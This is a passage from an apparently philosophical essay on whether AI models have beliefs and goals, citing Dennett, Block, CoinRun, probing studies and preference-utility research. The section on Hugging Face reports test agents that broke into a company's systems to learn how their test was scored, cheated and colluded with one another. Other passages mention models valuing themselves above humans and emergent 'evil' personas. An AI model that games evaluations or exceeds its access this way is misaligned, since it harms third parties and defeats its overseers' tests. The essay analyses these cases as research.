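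Smolin and Wilder's questions could help show whether a new prompt has changed a model's belief or only its statements. Suppose the prompt makes the model call a patient healthy. If its stated probability of illness falls but it still accepts the same bets on the patient being ill, its statement no longer matches the belief that guides its decisions. If all sixteen answers change together, a change of belief is the simpler explanation. But the questions would not expose a model that adjusted all its answers to fit a lie.

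### Whose belief is it?

If a model's beliefs depend on the conversation, it isn't obvious what holds them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) compares several candidates, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. One is the model itself, meaning its design and weights. Chalmers rejects this because the model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one conversation to the next to have a coherent character. Goldstein and Lederman also think no single set of beliefs and desires predicts the behaviour of the model as a whole.

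The hardware is another candidate, but a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and the same chip may be working on many unrelated conversations at once. Someone who ascribed beliefs to the chip would have to ascribe to it the beliefs from all those conversations.

That leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the calculations happen. Philosophers call this a virtual instance. A chatbot service may switch to a different model during a conversation, so Chalmers extends the idea to what he calls a thread. If the new model continues from the text so far, he counts the whole sequence as one individual.

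Smolin and Wilder used branching to measure how much the conversation matters. They took 30 cases from each domain and had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a probability. They then continued from each piece five separate times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. If only the weights mattered, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no closer to one another than to the rest.

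Shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. If those answers had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, for example, differences between pieces of reasoning would account for about seven points and differences between answers to the same piece for another seven. (These combine to about ten because their squares are added.) Smolin and Wilder tested this on only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither of which was the strongest in the study.

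They also asked all sixteen questions after each piece of reasoning. A latent belief inferred from one piece usually still helped to predict the answers after another, but one inferred from the same piece generally predicted them better, sometimes by a wide margin. Choosing whether to ascribe beliefs to the weights or to each conversation is therefore like choosing between Jones's pattern and Brown's. Ascribing a belief to the weights takes less work, because the observer infers it once for all conversations, but it predicts less accurately than inferring a new belief for each one. By Dennett's definition, both can be real patterns.

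The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. He thinks too little connects one step of the calculation with the next, apart from the transcript and the unchanged weights, so the character people seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that at each step the network also retrieves information it computed earlier. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what comes after the first hundred words or parts of words draws on 64,000 such links. They think this favours the virtual instance, even where a service changes models, because passing the transcript to a new model doesn't preserve these links. An interpretationist can attribute beliefs without settling this dispute about mechanism, but the mechanism may explain why the beliefs in a conversation are stable enough to predict anything.

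Beckmann and Butlin add another candidate for the mind, the persona. Companies train models to act as a helpful assistant, and a prompt can make the same model play someone else. In some experiments, researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it began to behave like a broadly "evil" character in conversations unrelated to code. One change of persona then predicts many changes in behaviour that would otherwise look unconnected. Beckmann and Butlin consider whether the mind is a persona within one conversation or a persona of the model across many conversations, but they don't choose between these two views and the virtual instance.

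Smolin and Wilder didn't compare personas, but a researcher could use their method to do so by asking the sixteen questions about the same patient twice, first telling the model to act as a cautious doctor and then as an official short of money. If only the thresholds changed and the latent belief stayed the same, the two personas would share a belief and differ in what they wanted. If the latent belief also changed, that would be a reason to ascribe beliefs to each persona separately.

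### Make-believe

Some philosophers and scientists think that talk of a chatbot's beliefs reveals more about the people talking than about the chatbot. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare it to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". People are used to language coming from minds, so fluent text gives them the impression of a mind even when there is too little evidence for one. A chatbot that stays consistent for longer might only strengthen that impression.

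This is a good reason to distrust how a conversation feels, but a weaker objection to Smolin and Wilder, who tested their predictions on answers they hadn't used to make them. An observer who saw beliefs that weren't there would have no reason to predict those answers better than chance. Smolin and Wilder do accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still refuse to call the latent number a belief.

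In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, but that users play a game of make-believe in which they do. The usual example of users being fooled involves ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what people typed and asking simple questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she could have been imagining a therapist without believing that there was one.

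Make-believe can still teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where Crotone is. In the same way, Mallory says, a user can learn from a digital assistant that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. A fictionalist could also treat *z* as a belief that we imagine the model has because this helps us predict what it will do. Dennett would reply that the boot comparison works because Italy is shaped like a boot, and that the fiction of belief works only because the model's answers follow a real pattern.

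Fictionalism also leaves most of the practical questions unanswered. Beckmann and Butlin point out that someone who ascribes beliefs to a model only as a useful fiction still has to decide which of its answers belong to the same believer.

Mallory's separate claim that chatbot text is meaningless rests on several theories of meaning, one of which says that words mean something only if the speaker intends to communicate. He grants that his argument covers only the chatbots of his time, and that a network might represent things internally even if its text means nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that a model's text can inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it, as a photocopy does. But they point out that this idea has difficulty with cases where a model introduces a new name for something no human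 writer has named. An interpretationist could explain the name by saying that the model intends to refer to the thing. Smolin and Wilder's questions don't test for such intentions, since a model can have a predictable degree of belief about a patient's kidneys without intending to communicate anything.

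## Do goals predict what trained agents do in new situations?

In their instructions, Smolin and Wilder mostly told the models what to aim for. Training can also give a network a goal that nobody wrote down, which an observer has to infer from its behaviour. This is the hard test for the intentional stance, because several goals can fit everything the network did in training but predict different behaviour in new situations.

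### The coin at the end of the level

The usual example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play it by rewarding it for getting the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. They then tested the network on levels with the coin somewhere else. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully but tended to run to the end of the level, even when that meant missing the coin.

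Until the coin moved, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the same behaviour, so more training data of the same kind could not have separated them. Suppose "get the coin" takes ten fewer bits to state than "go right". Under Orseau and colleagues' method, it starts out 1,024 times more likely, and that ratio is the same after a million training levels because both goals predict every move equally well.

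A few new levels can reverse this. Suppose that, where the two goals imply different routes, a network with either goal has a 95 percent chance of taking the route that goal implies and a 5 percent chance of taking the other. Running past the coin is then 19 times as likely under "go right" as under the other goal, so each level where the network does this adds about 4.2 bits of evidence for "go right". Three such levels add 12.7 bits, which more than cancels the ten-bit head start.

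An observer who has seen only the training levels faces a case of Dennett's indeterminacy, but this case is easier to resolve than Brown and Jones's disagreement over Ella. There was already a fact about what the network would do if someone moved the coin, and the researchers could discover it by moving the coin and watching.

Moving the coin still leaves several goals possible. The network might "want" to go right, to reach the end of the level, or to reach anything that looks like the end of a level. Further tests could distinguish between some of these goals, for example by putting a copy of the end wall in the middle of a level.

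The intentional stance also predicted behavior fairly well here once the observer attributed the right goal to the network. Someone who thinks the network wants to go right can predict that it will jump over a pit it has never seen. The mistake was to assume that the network had learned the goal its trainers intended.

### Able but not trying

When an agent fails to do what a goal predicts, it may lack the goal or it may lack the ability. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate the two, so a mouse that wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure only how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

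GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak model can score 1 if it does its best. (A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.)

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

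- **Information gathering.** The model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent.
- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** The model also has to build the two towers step by step. Each action has a 20 percent chance of turning into a random one, and 20 percent of the replies include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
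- **Combined.** The model has to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by giving it each part of a task separately. For example, they asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made errors of that size but always chose the best tower according to its own estimates.

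With four blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. Suppose measuring errors would limit a model to an average of 16.8 cm at best, and its towers actually average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

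The missing measurements matter. If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm high, measuring each once gives the wrong order about one time in three. Averaging ten measurements of each reduces this to one in ten.

The models' scores did not depend only on how well they performed the task. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built towers about as well there as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the other models at the full task. Long conversations don't fully explain the drop on the full task, since the Gemini models generally did better when they went through the parts one by one in a single long conversation.

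One could still use the intentional stance by ascribing another goal to the models, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have produced something like this, since companies may train models to keep their answers short. As with Dennett's lectern, the extra goal is only worth ascribing if it predicts something new, and there is some evidence that it does. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers measured how readily each model rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

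The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is careless even when it only has to measure one block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. All the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they often made up the replies that the simulation was supposed to give.

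Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness is objective, accept that this approach could in theory handle some of their awkward cases, such as a stone that craves cheese but can't move. The best result the stone can achieve is the same as the random one, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the stone gets no score, which seems right.

### One ranking of five hundred outcomes

Everitt and colleagues studied only goals they had given the models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that models have without being given any. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which outcome each model would prefer.

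They tried to fit all of a model's choices with one utility function. Since a model may answer the same question differently at different times, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*). The predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* 76 percent of the time.

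A utility function can only fit well if the preferences are mostly consistent. If a model prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of average utilities can match all three. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in one of every four such sets of comparisons, on average. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent were cycles. Larger models also had clearer preferences and answered more consistently when the same comparison was presented differently.

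In Dennett's terms, this is a good sign of a real pattern. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the utility function summarises all the comparisons with 1,000 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They report that some of these value systems are disturbing, including cases where a model values itself above human beings.

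One objection is that models' answers depend on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested models on survey questions about people's values, reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of the full text. Neither change affects the meaning, but both significantly altered every model's answers.

Mazeika and colleagues partly allow for this by asking each question in both orders and combining the results. This removes a simple bias towards the option listed first, but it also hides how large the bias is. If a model chooses *x* 90 percent of the time when *x* comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the combined figure is 70 percent, which looks like a moderate preference for *x*. But when someone asks the question once, the chance that the model chooses *x* is either 90 or 50 percent, depending on the order.

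Researchers often treat unreliable choices as mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the exponential choice rule used in maximum entropy goal-directedness with "lapses", in which the model picks an option at random, regardless of utility. Lapses work for occasional slips, but a bias towards the option listed first is predictable, so a lapse rate alone would leave out part of the pattern.

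Another consistency check uses money. If a model values one apartment at $50 a month more than a second, and the second at $30 more than a third, it should accept $80 a month as fair compensation for moving from the first to the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility in dollars can reproduce models' average judgments of this kind, and concludes that it cannot. But those judgments concern the preferences of a person described to the model, so they are weaker evidence about what the model itself prefers.

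The most important objection for prediction is that the utilities may predict only more answers of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of choices not used to fit them, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9 percent. So the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found is not limited to the models they tested. But the study also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

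That gap is similar to the one that moving the coin revealed. If a model's preference for an outcome were a goal in the ordinary sense, offering that outcome as a reward should affect what the model does, as cheese affects which way a mouse runs. A ranking that predicts a model's answers to 500-outcome questionnaires but not its behaviour is still a real pattern in the answers, though calling it a value system suggests that it predicts behaviour too.

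### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

Outside the laboratory, people often have to infer an agent's goal after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why they did this. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

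METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored. This is a different goal from stealing the answers, which would be the obvious guess.

The most direct evidence was the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label their reasons, with more than one label allowed per agent.

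| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels barely separate the two main motives, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both. When the AI system had to name one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling, and it was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved.

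The agents' existing knowledge is better evidence. Many were confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution. They also had a way to produce the code that counted as proof of success. If they had only wanted the right answer, they could have submitted the code and stopped. They went on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so submitting the code would have earned full marks.

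Dennett says that a false belief needs a special explanation, and there is one in this case. The agents had read the research paper that describes the test and concluded from it that the scorer would inspect their work. That belief makes sense of the days they spent trying to learn about the scorer, which would otherwise look pointless.

The two motives also lead to different predictions. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, truthfully telling them that it checked only the code should have removed most of their reason for the break-in, though they would probably still have cheated. If they were looking for genuine solutions, they would have had as much reason to break in as before. Agents trying to understand the scorer should also have lost interest in Hugging Face once they stopped expecting to learn anything about scoring there. Activity did fall after the search produced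 nothing useful, but this is weak support because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about the same time. Nobody has tried correcting the agents' belief about the scorer, and METR could not have done so because it had no access to the main model involved.

The goal of passing the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Adding a goal of helping other agents could explain this, and their written reasoning often supports it. But an OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate whether that training caused the behavior. If it did, the training record might be a better predictor of when agents help each other than a general goal of helping.

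### When to stop asking what the network wants

The training record is information from the design stance, and it is most useful when behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the goal, such as the order of two options. The model described earlier chooses *x* 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, knowing only which outcome the model prefers saves about 0.12 bits per answer compared with a coin toss, and knowing only which option comes first saves the same amount. Knowing both saves 0.27 bits. A predictor who uses only the model's preference therefore gives up more than half of the available saving.

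The description "it tends to pick whatever comes first" predicts the same answers as an invented desire to choose the first option, without adding anything to the model's goals. It also suggests the obvious remedy of asking in both orders.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a mixed result. The agent it tested coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. An agent pursuing a goal should be able to handle both. But things that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task also affected its behaviour. The task's goal was therefore a good guide to the agent's behaviour in some new situations and a poor one in others, and the only way to find out which was to test the agent.

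A habit can also make an agent look more determined than it is. Everitt and colleagues used the number of times a model measured a block as a sign of persistence, but found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. From the intentional stance, a model that measures one block dozens of times is being very careful, while from the design stance it is a system trained to continue text, and a long run of identical lines makes another more likely. To tell these explanations apart, one could make each measurement exact, so that repeating it is useless, and see whether the model keeps measuring.

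An observer can use the design stance without studying billions of weights. In CoinRun, the observer only needs to know that the coin was always on the right during training. This doesn't reveal which goal the network learned, but it gives the observer a reason to move the coin and see what the network does. Once the network has run past the coin a few times, the observer can return to the intentional stance and attribute to the network a goal that predicts its behavior better.

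## Does it matter what happens inside the system?

Moving the coin in CoinRun was enough to show which goal predicted the network's behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block thinks that a machine could pass every behavioural test of this kind and still have no thoughts. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines programmers preparing a machine for a typed conversation of up to an hour. They write one sensible reply to each sentence a judge might open with, perhaps the reply Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They then write a reply to everything the judge might say next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine stores these possible conversations as a branching tree, follows the branch that matches what the judge has typed, and prints the next reply.

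Someone who assumed they were talking to Aunt Bertha could predict this machine as well as they could her. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He was arguing against defining intelligence, by which he means thought or reason, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The example also threatens Dennett's claim that anything we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer, since a thing without thoughts presumably has no beliefs.

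Block accepts that a thinker could work differently from people. If we traded with Martians and exchanged films with them for years, and psychologists then found that they processed information quite differently from us, he would still call them intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour involve no thinking. In one of his examples, a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Both opponents can predict his moves by looking for good ones, but he has no chess plans of his own.

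In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a whole human body run by remote control. We can predict what the body does by ascribing beliefs to it, but they don't seem to be the body's own beliefs. Dennett could answer that we predict more by ascribing them to the operator, or to the operator and body together. If someone whispers to the operator that a bridge is unsafe, for example, the body will avoid the bridge, although nobody has told the body anything. This answer fails if the operator is a lookup table like Aunt Bertha's, because Block's programmers finished their work before the test began, whereas a human operator hears each question before answering it.

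### How big is the table?

Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller because only the judge's sentences can vary, but fifty of them still require about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ stored replies.

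Much shorter conversations already need an enormous tree. The times below assume that both sides speak twenty-word sentences at 200 words a minute.

| Sentences from the judge | Length of conversation | Replies to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 seconds | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 24 seconds | 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 48 seconds | 10⁶⁰ |
| 8 | 1 minute 36 seconds | 10¹²⁰ |
| 50 | 10 minutes | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Stuart Shieber's *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits. At five bits a word, a twenty-word reply takes about 100 bits. On Block's figures, a table that used the entire universe for storage could therefore cover at most seven sentences from the judge.

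In his own estimate, Shieber rounds the universe's storage capacity up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. At five bits a word, each further word multiplies the number of possible conversations by 32, so the table would fill that storage after about 140 words, less than a minute of talk. Making the table ten thousand times larger would extend the conversation by fewer than three words.

Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, shortens the limit further by counting the time that signals take to cross the machine. If the table were the size of a galaxy, signals would take far too long to cross it for the machine to answer the judge the same day. In a blog post about the paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he concludes that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

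A judge sees only a few replies, and a small table might happen to contain them. Shieber deals with this by sampling conversations at random. If a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it will do so in more than three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones is about one in 10²⁷. Human judges don't choose at random, though, and many will start with common topics such as the weather. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a relatively small tree with tricks like those in ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored by the test, but a judge could expose it by asking stranger questions.

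### Does the size of the universe matter?

Dennett's reply to Block also relied on the size of the table. According to Block, Dennett responded to an early version of the argument at a 1978 conference by adding a condition to the definition of intelligence. Under the new definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work.

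Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without knowing what life is, and it wouldn't help to reply that paper clips were too expensive to make. He adds that Dennett's condition concerns how the machine produces its replies. Anyone who adopts it accepts Block's conclusion that behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter.

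The condition also fails to exclude a robot Block imagines, whose computer tracks every particle in your body and works out how your fingers would move in response to each question. The robot predicts you by physics, as Nozick's Martians do. This involves no explosion, because the computer solves the same equations repeatedly, however long the conversation lasts. Block thinks the robot only calculates how particles move and doesn't think, but he admits that he hasn't fully argued for this. The example is less convincing than the table, because the computer goes through a counterpart of everything that happens in your brain, in the same order, including any internal process that thinking requires.

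Dennett's reply works if he meant that successful prediction is very good evidence of belief, because facts about the universe rule out the table as an explanation of anything we will ever meet. It fails if he meant that being a believer *is* being predictable from the intentional stance, since one imaginable counterexample refutes that claim whatever the universe is like. Shieber accepts this distinction. He grants that Block is right in principle and defends the test as evidence. Dennett's phrase about believers in the full sense suggests the stronger claim about what a believer is, but he gives up that claim by adding his condition.

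McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, also challenges Block on the principle. He assumes that scientists may one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up programs by replacing calculations with stored results, and software can do this automatically. If software did this to the whole mind-modeling program, the result could be Block's table. McDermott argues that we should ascribe to this "optimized" version whatever mental states we would ascribe to the original. He thinks we should compare a person with the whole system, including the table, rather than with the trivial look-up procedure alone.

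This makes it harder to dismiss the table immediately, but an optimisation can preserve a program's answers without preserving everything else about it. If the software fills in the table by running the original program on every possible conversation, any thinking may happen during those runs, and the table only stores the results. Block would call the table unintelligent even if it arose by a cosmic accident, because the machine does so little with a question when it arrives.

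Dennett's definition of a real pattern doesn't exclude the table either. A program that used Aunt Bertha's beliefs and goals to work out what she would say might be very long, but it would be tiny compared with a list of 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. The table can therefore be compressed enormously, so the pattern in it is real by that definition. The definition doesn't settle whether the machine has those beliefs or only stores what someone with them would say.

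### Two calculators

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2021), argues that compression can't tell us which algorithm a system uses, because two different algorithms can produce the same answers. For example, one calculator might work out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights together, while another looks up the answer in a table of the 100 products of one-digit numbers. Both give 56, so if our data consist only of questions and answers, either description fits both calculators equally well. The rule for repeated addition is probably shorter than a list of 100 products, so if we chose the shorter description, we would say that both calculators add, and we would be wrong about one of them.

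Data on processing time might distinguish the two calculators. The one that adds should take longer over 7 × 8 than over 2 × 8, while the other should take about the same time for both. Millhouse grants this, but objects that Dennett never says how rich the data must be before we can draw conclusions about what is really in the system. Dennett could also add a record of the calculator's internal states to the data before compressing them. But we would have to identify those states first, whereas we are supposed to infer beliefs from behaviour.

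Millhouse instead asks how much work it takes to interpret the physical system as an instance of the model. If the model really describes the system, a short program should be able to translate the system's physical states into the model's states. According to a passage quoted in Geometry Matters, the translation is simple when the physical states that stand for one state of the model resemble one another and differ from those that stand for other states. In the adding calculator, some component holds 8, then 16, then 24, and a short program can read these totals from its voltages. Nothing in the look-up calculator goes through these values, so a program that produced the totals from its physical states would have to do the addition itself.

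Scientists can make the same mistake with brains. *Really real patterns*, the Santa Fe Institute's short account of Millhouse's paper, mentions researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

Block's table would probably do badly by Millhouse's standard. The machine's state is a position in the tree. Very many positions follow conversations that would have led Aunt Bertha to believe that it is raining, and they are scattered across the tree with nothing physical in common. To pick them out, an interpreter would have to reconstruct each conversation and work out what she would conclude from it. The interpreter would be doing her reasoning, using the machine's state only as a record of what the judge had typed. Dennett could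 therefore agree with Block about the table and still say that beliefs are patterns, but the patterns would have to be in the machine's internal states as well as in its replies.

### Reading a language model's activations

A language model is far easier to inspect than a brain. Researchers can record all its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. They often interpret these by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact about the text from the activations alone.

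Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 experiment on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. It learned to continue the lists with mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, or about one square per board.

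This doesn't prove that the network keeps track of the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and a powerful probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from that list. Attributing the probe's work to the network would be the same mistake as finding running totals in the look-up calculator. Researchers can check by changing the numbers that the probe reads as a black disc so that it reads them as a white one. If the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, it must be using those numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein regard such experiments as good evidence that the activations affect what these networks do.

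In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, restate them:

- Accuracy: the representation should be true in cases where we would expect the system to get things right.
- Coherence: it should fit with the system's other representations, so that the system doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true.
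- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- Use: it should help to produce what the system does.

In Othello-GPT, the low error rate in decoding the board state from the network's activations supports the claim that its representation of the board is accurate. Changing those activations tests whether the network uses the representation to predict moves. It is hard to test whether the network represents things the same way across different domains, because it was trained only on Othello.

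In language models, researchers have looked for a "truth direction", a weighted sum of the activations that tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. An early probe was trained only on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later found two directions, which may explain the failure. One direction separates true from false in general, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The table illustrates this with made-up values.

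| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| China is not smaller than the Vatican | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe that has seen only sentences like those in the top two rows may learn the sum, which perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones. On negated sentences the sum is always zero, so the probe can only guess. The general direction would have worked for all four rows. Friedman and Duede report that there is still no consensus on whether language models have beliefs by these standards. Evidence on accuracy and uniformity has improved, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on use unclear.

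In 2025, David Chalmers set out a more ambitious programme, propositional interpretability, which would explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. He would like researchers to build a "thought log" that records all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change. The log has to separate what the system believes from what it wants or is only supposing for the sake of argument, so a probe for truth isn't enough to build it.

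### Why a probe needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't make these distinctions by looking only at activations. One reason is that a probe detects whatever separates the examples it was trained on, which may not be the property the researchers meant to detect. Suppose they label 1,000 statements as true or false, and experts are mistaken about 20 of them. A probe that tracked expert opinion perfectly would score 98 percent as a detector of truth. To learn whether a probe tracks truth or expert opinion, the researchers would have to check how it classifies those 20 statements.

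The concepts researchers look for also affect what they find. Searching Othello-GPT for "black" and "white" gives very different results from searching it for "mine" and "yours". A black disc belongs to the player about to move on half the turns and to the opponent on the other half, so a network can represent whose disc it is without any simple representation of its colour.

Friedman and Duede mainly worry that a probe may be unable to tell belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything she says in court on that basis, without believing it. Her acceptance guides her actions, is fairly coherent and covers many subjects, so it could meet most of the standards for a belief. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one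 context to another. We could test whether the lawyer believes her client is innocent by offering her a private bet on it. To test a language model, researchers would have to vary the stakes while holding the evidence fixed, then vary the evidence while holding the stakes fixed. Smolin and Wilder's matched bets and decisions vary the stakes in this way.

This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but it doesn't show that probes are useless. Once researchers have chosen the right contexts, they could run a probe in each one and see whether the representation changes with the stakes. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine internal methods with severe behavioural tests in many settings. They compare this with neuroscience, where researchers also need to study behaviour to understand what the brain is doing.

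### Rabbits and habits

An experiment with a rhyming couplet shows what the combination can achieve. If we assume that a language model completing a couplet wants the line to rhyme, we can predict that it will end on a rhyming word, but not how it will choose that word. The model may choose the word in advance and build the line towards it, or it may produce the same poem by writing word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end.

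Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. They found activity representing the word "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and did not rhyme.

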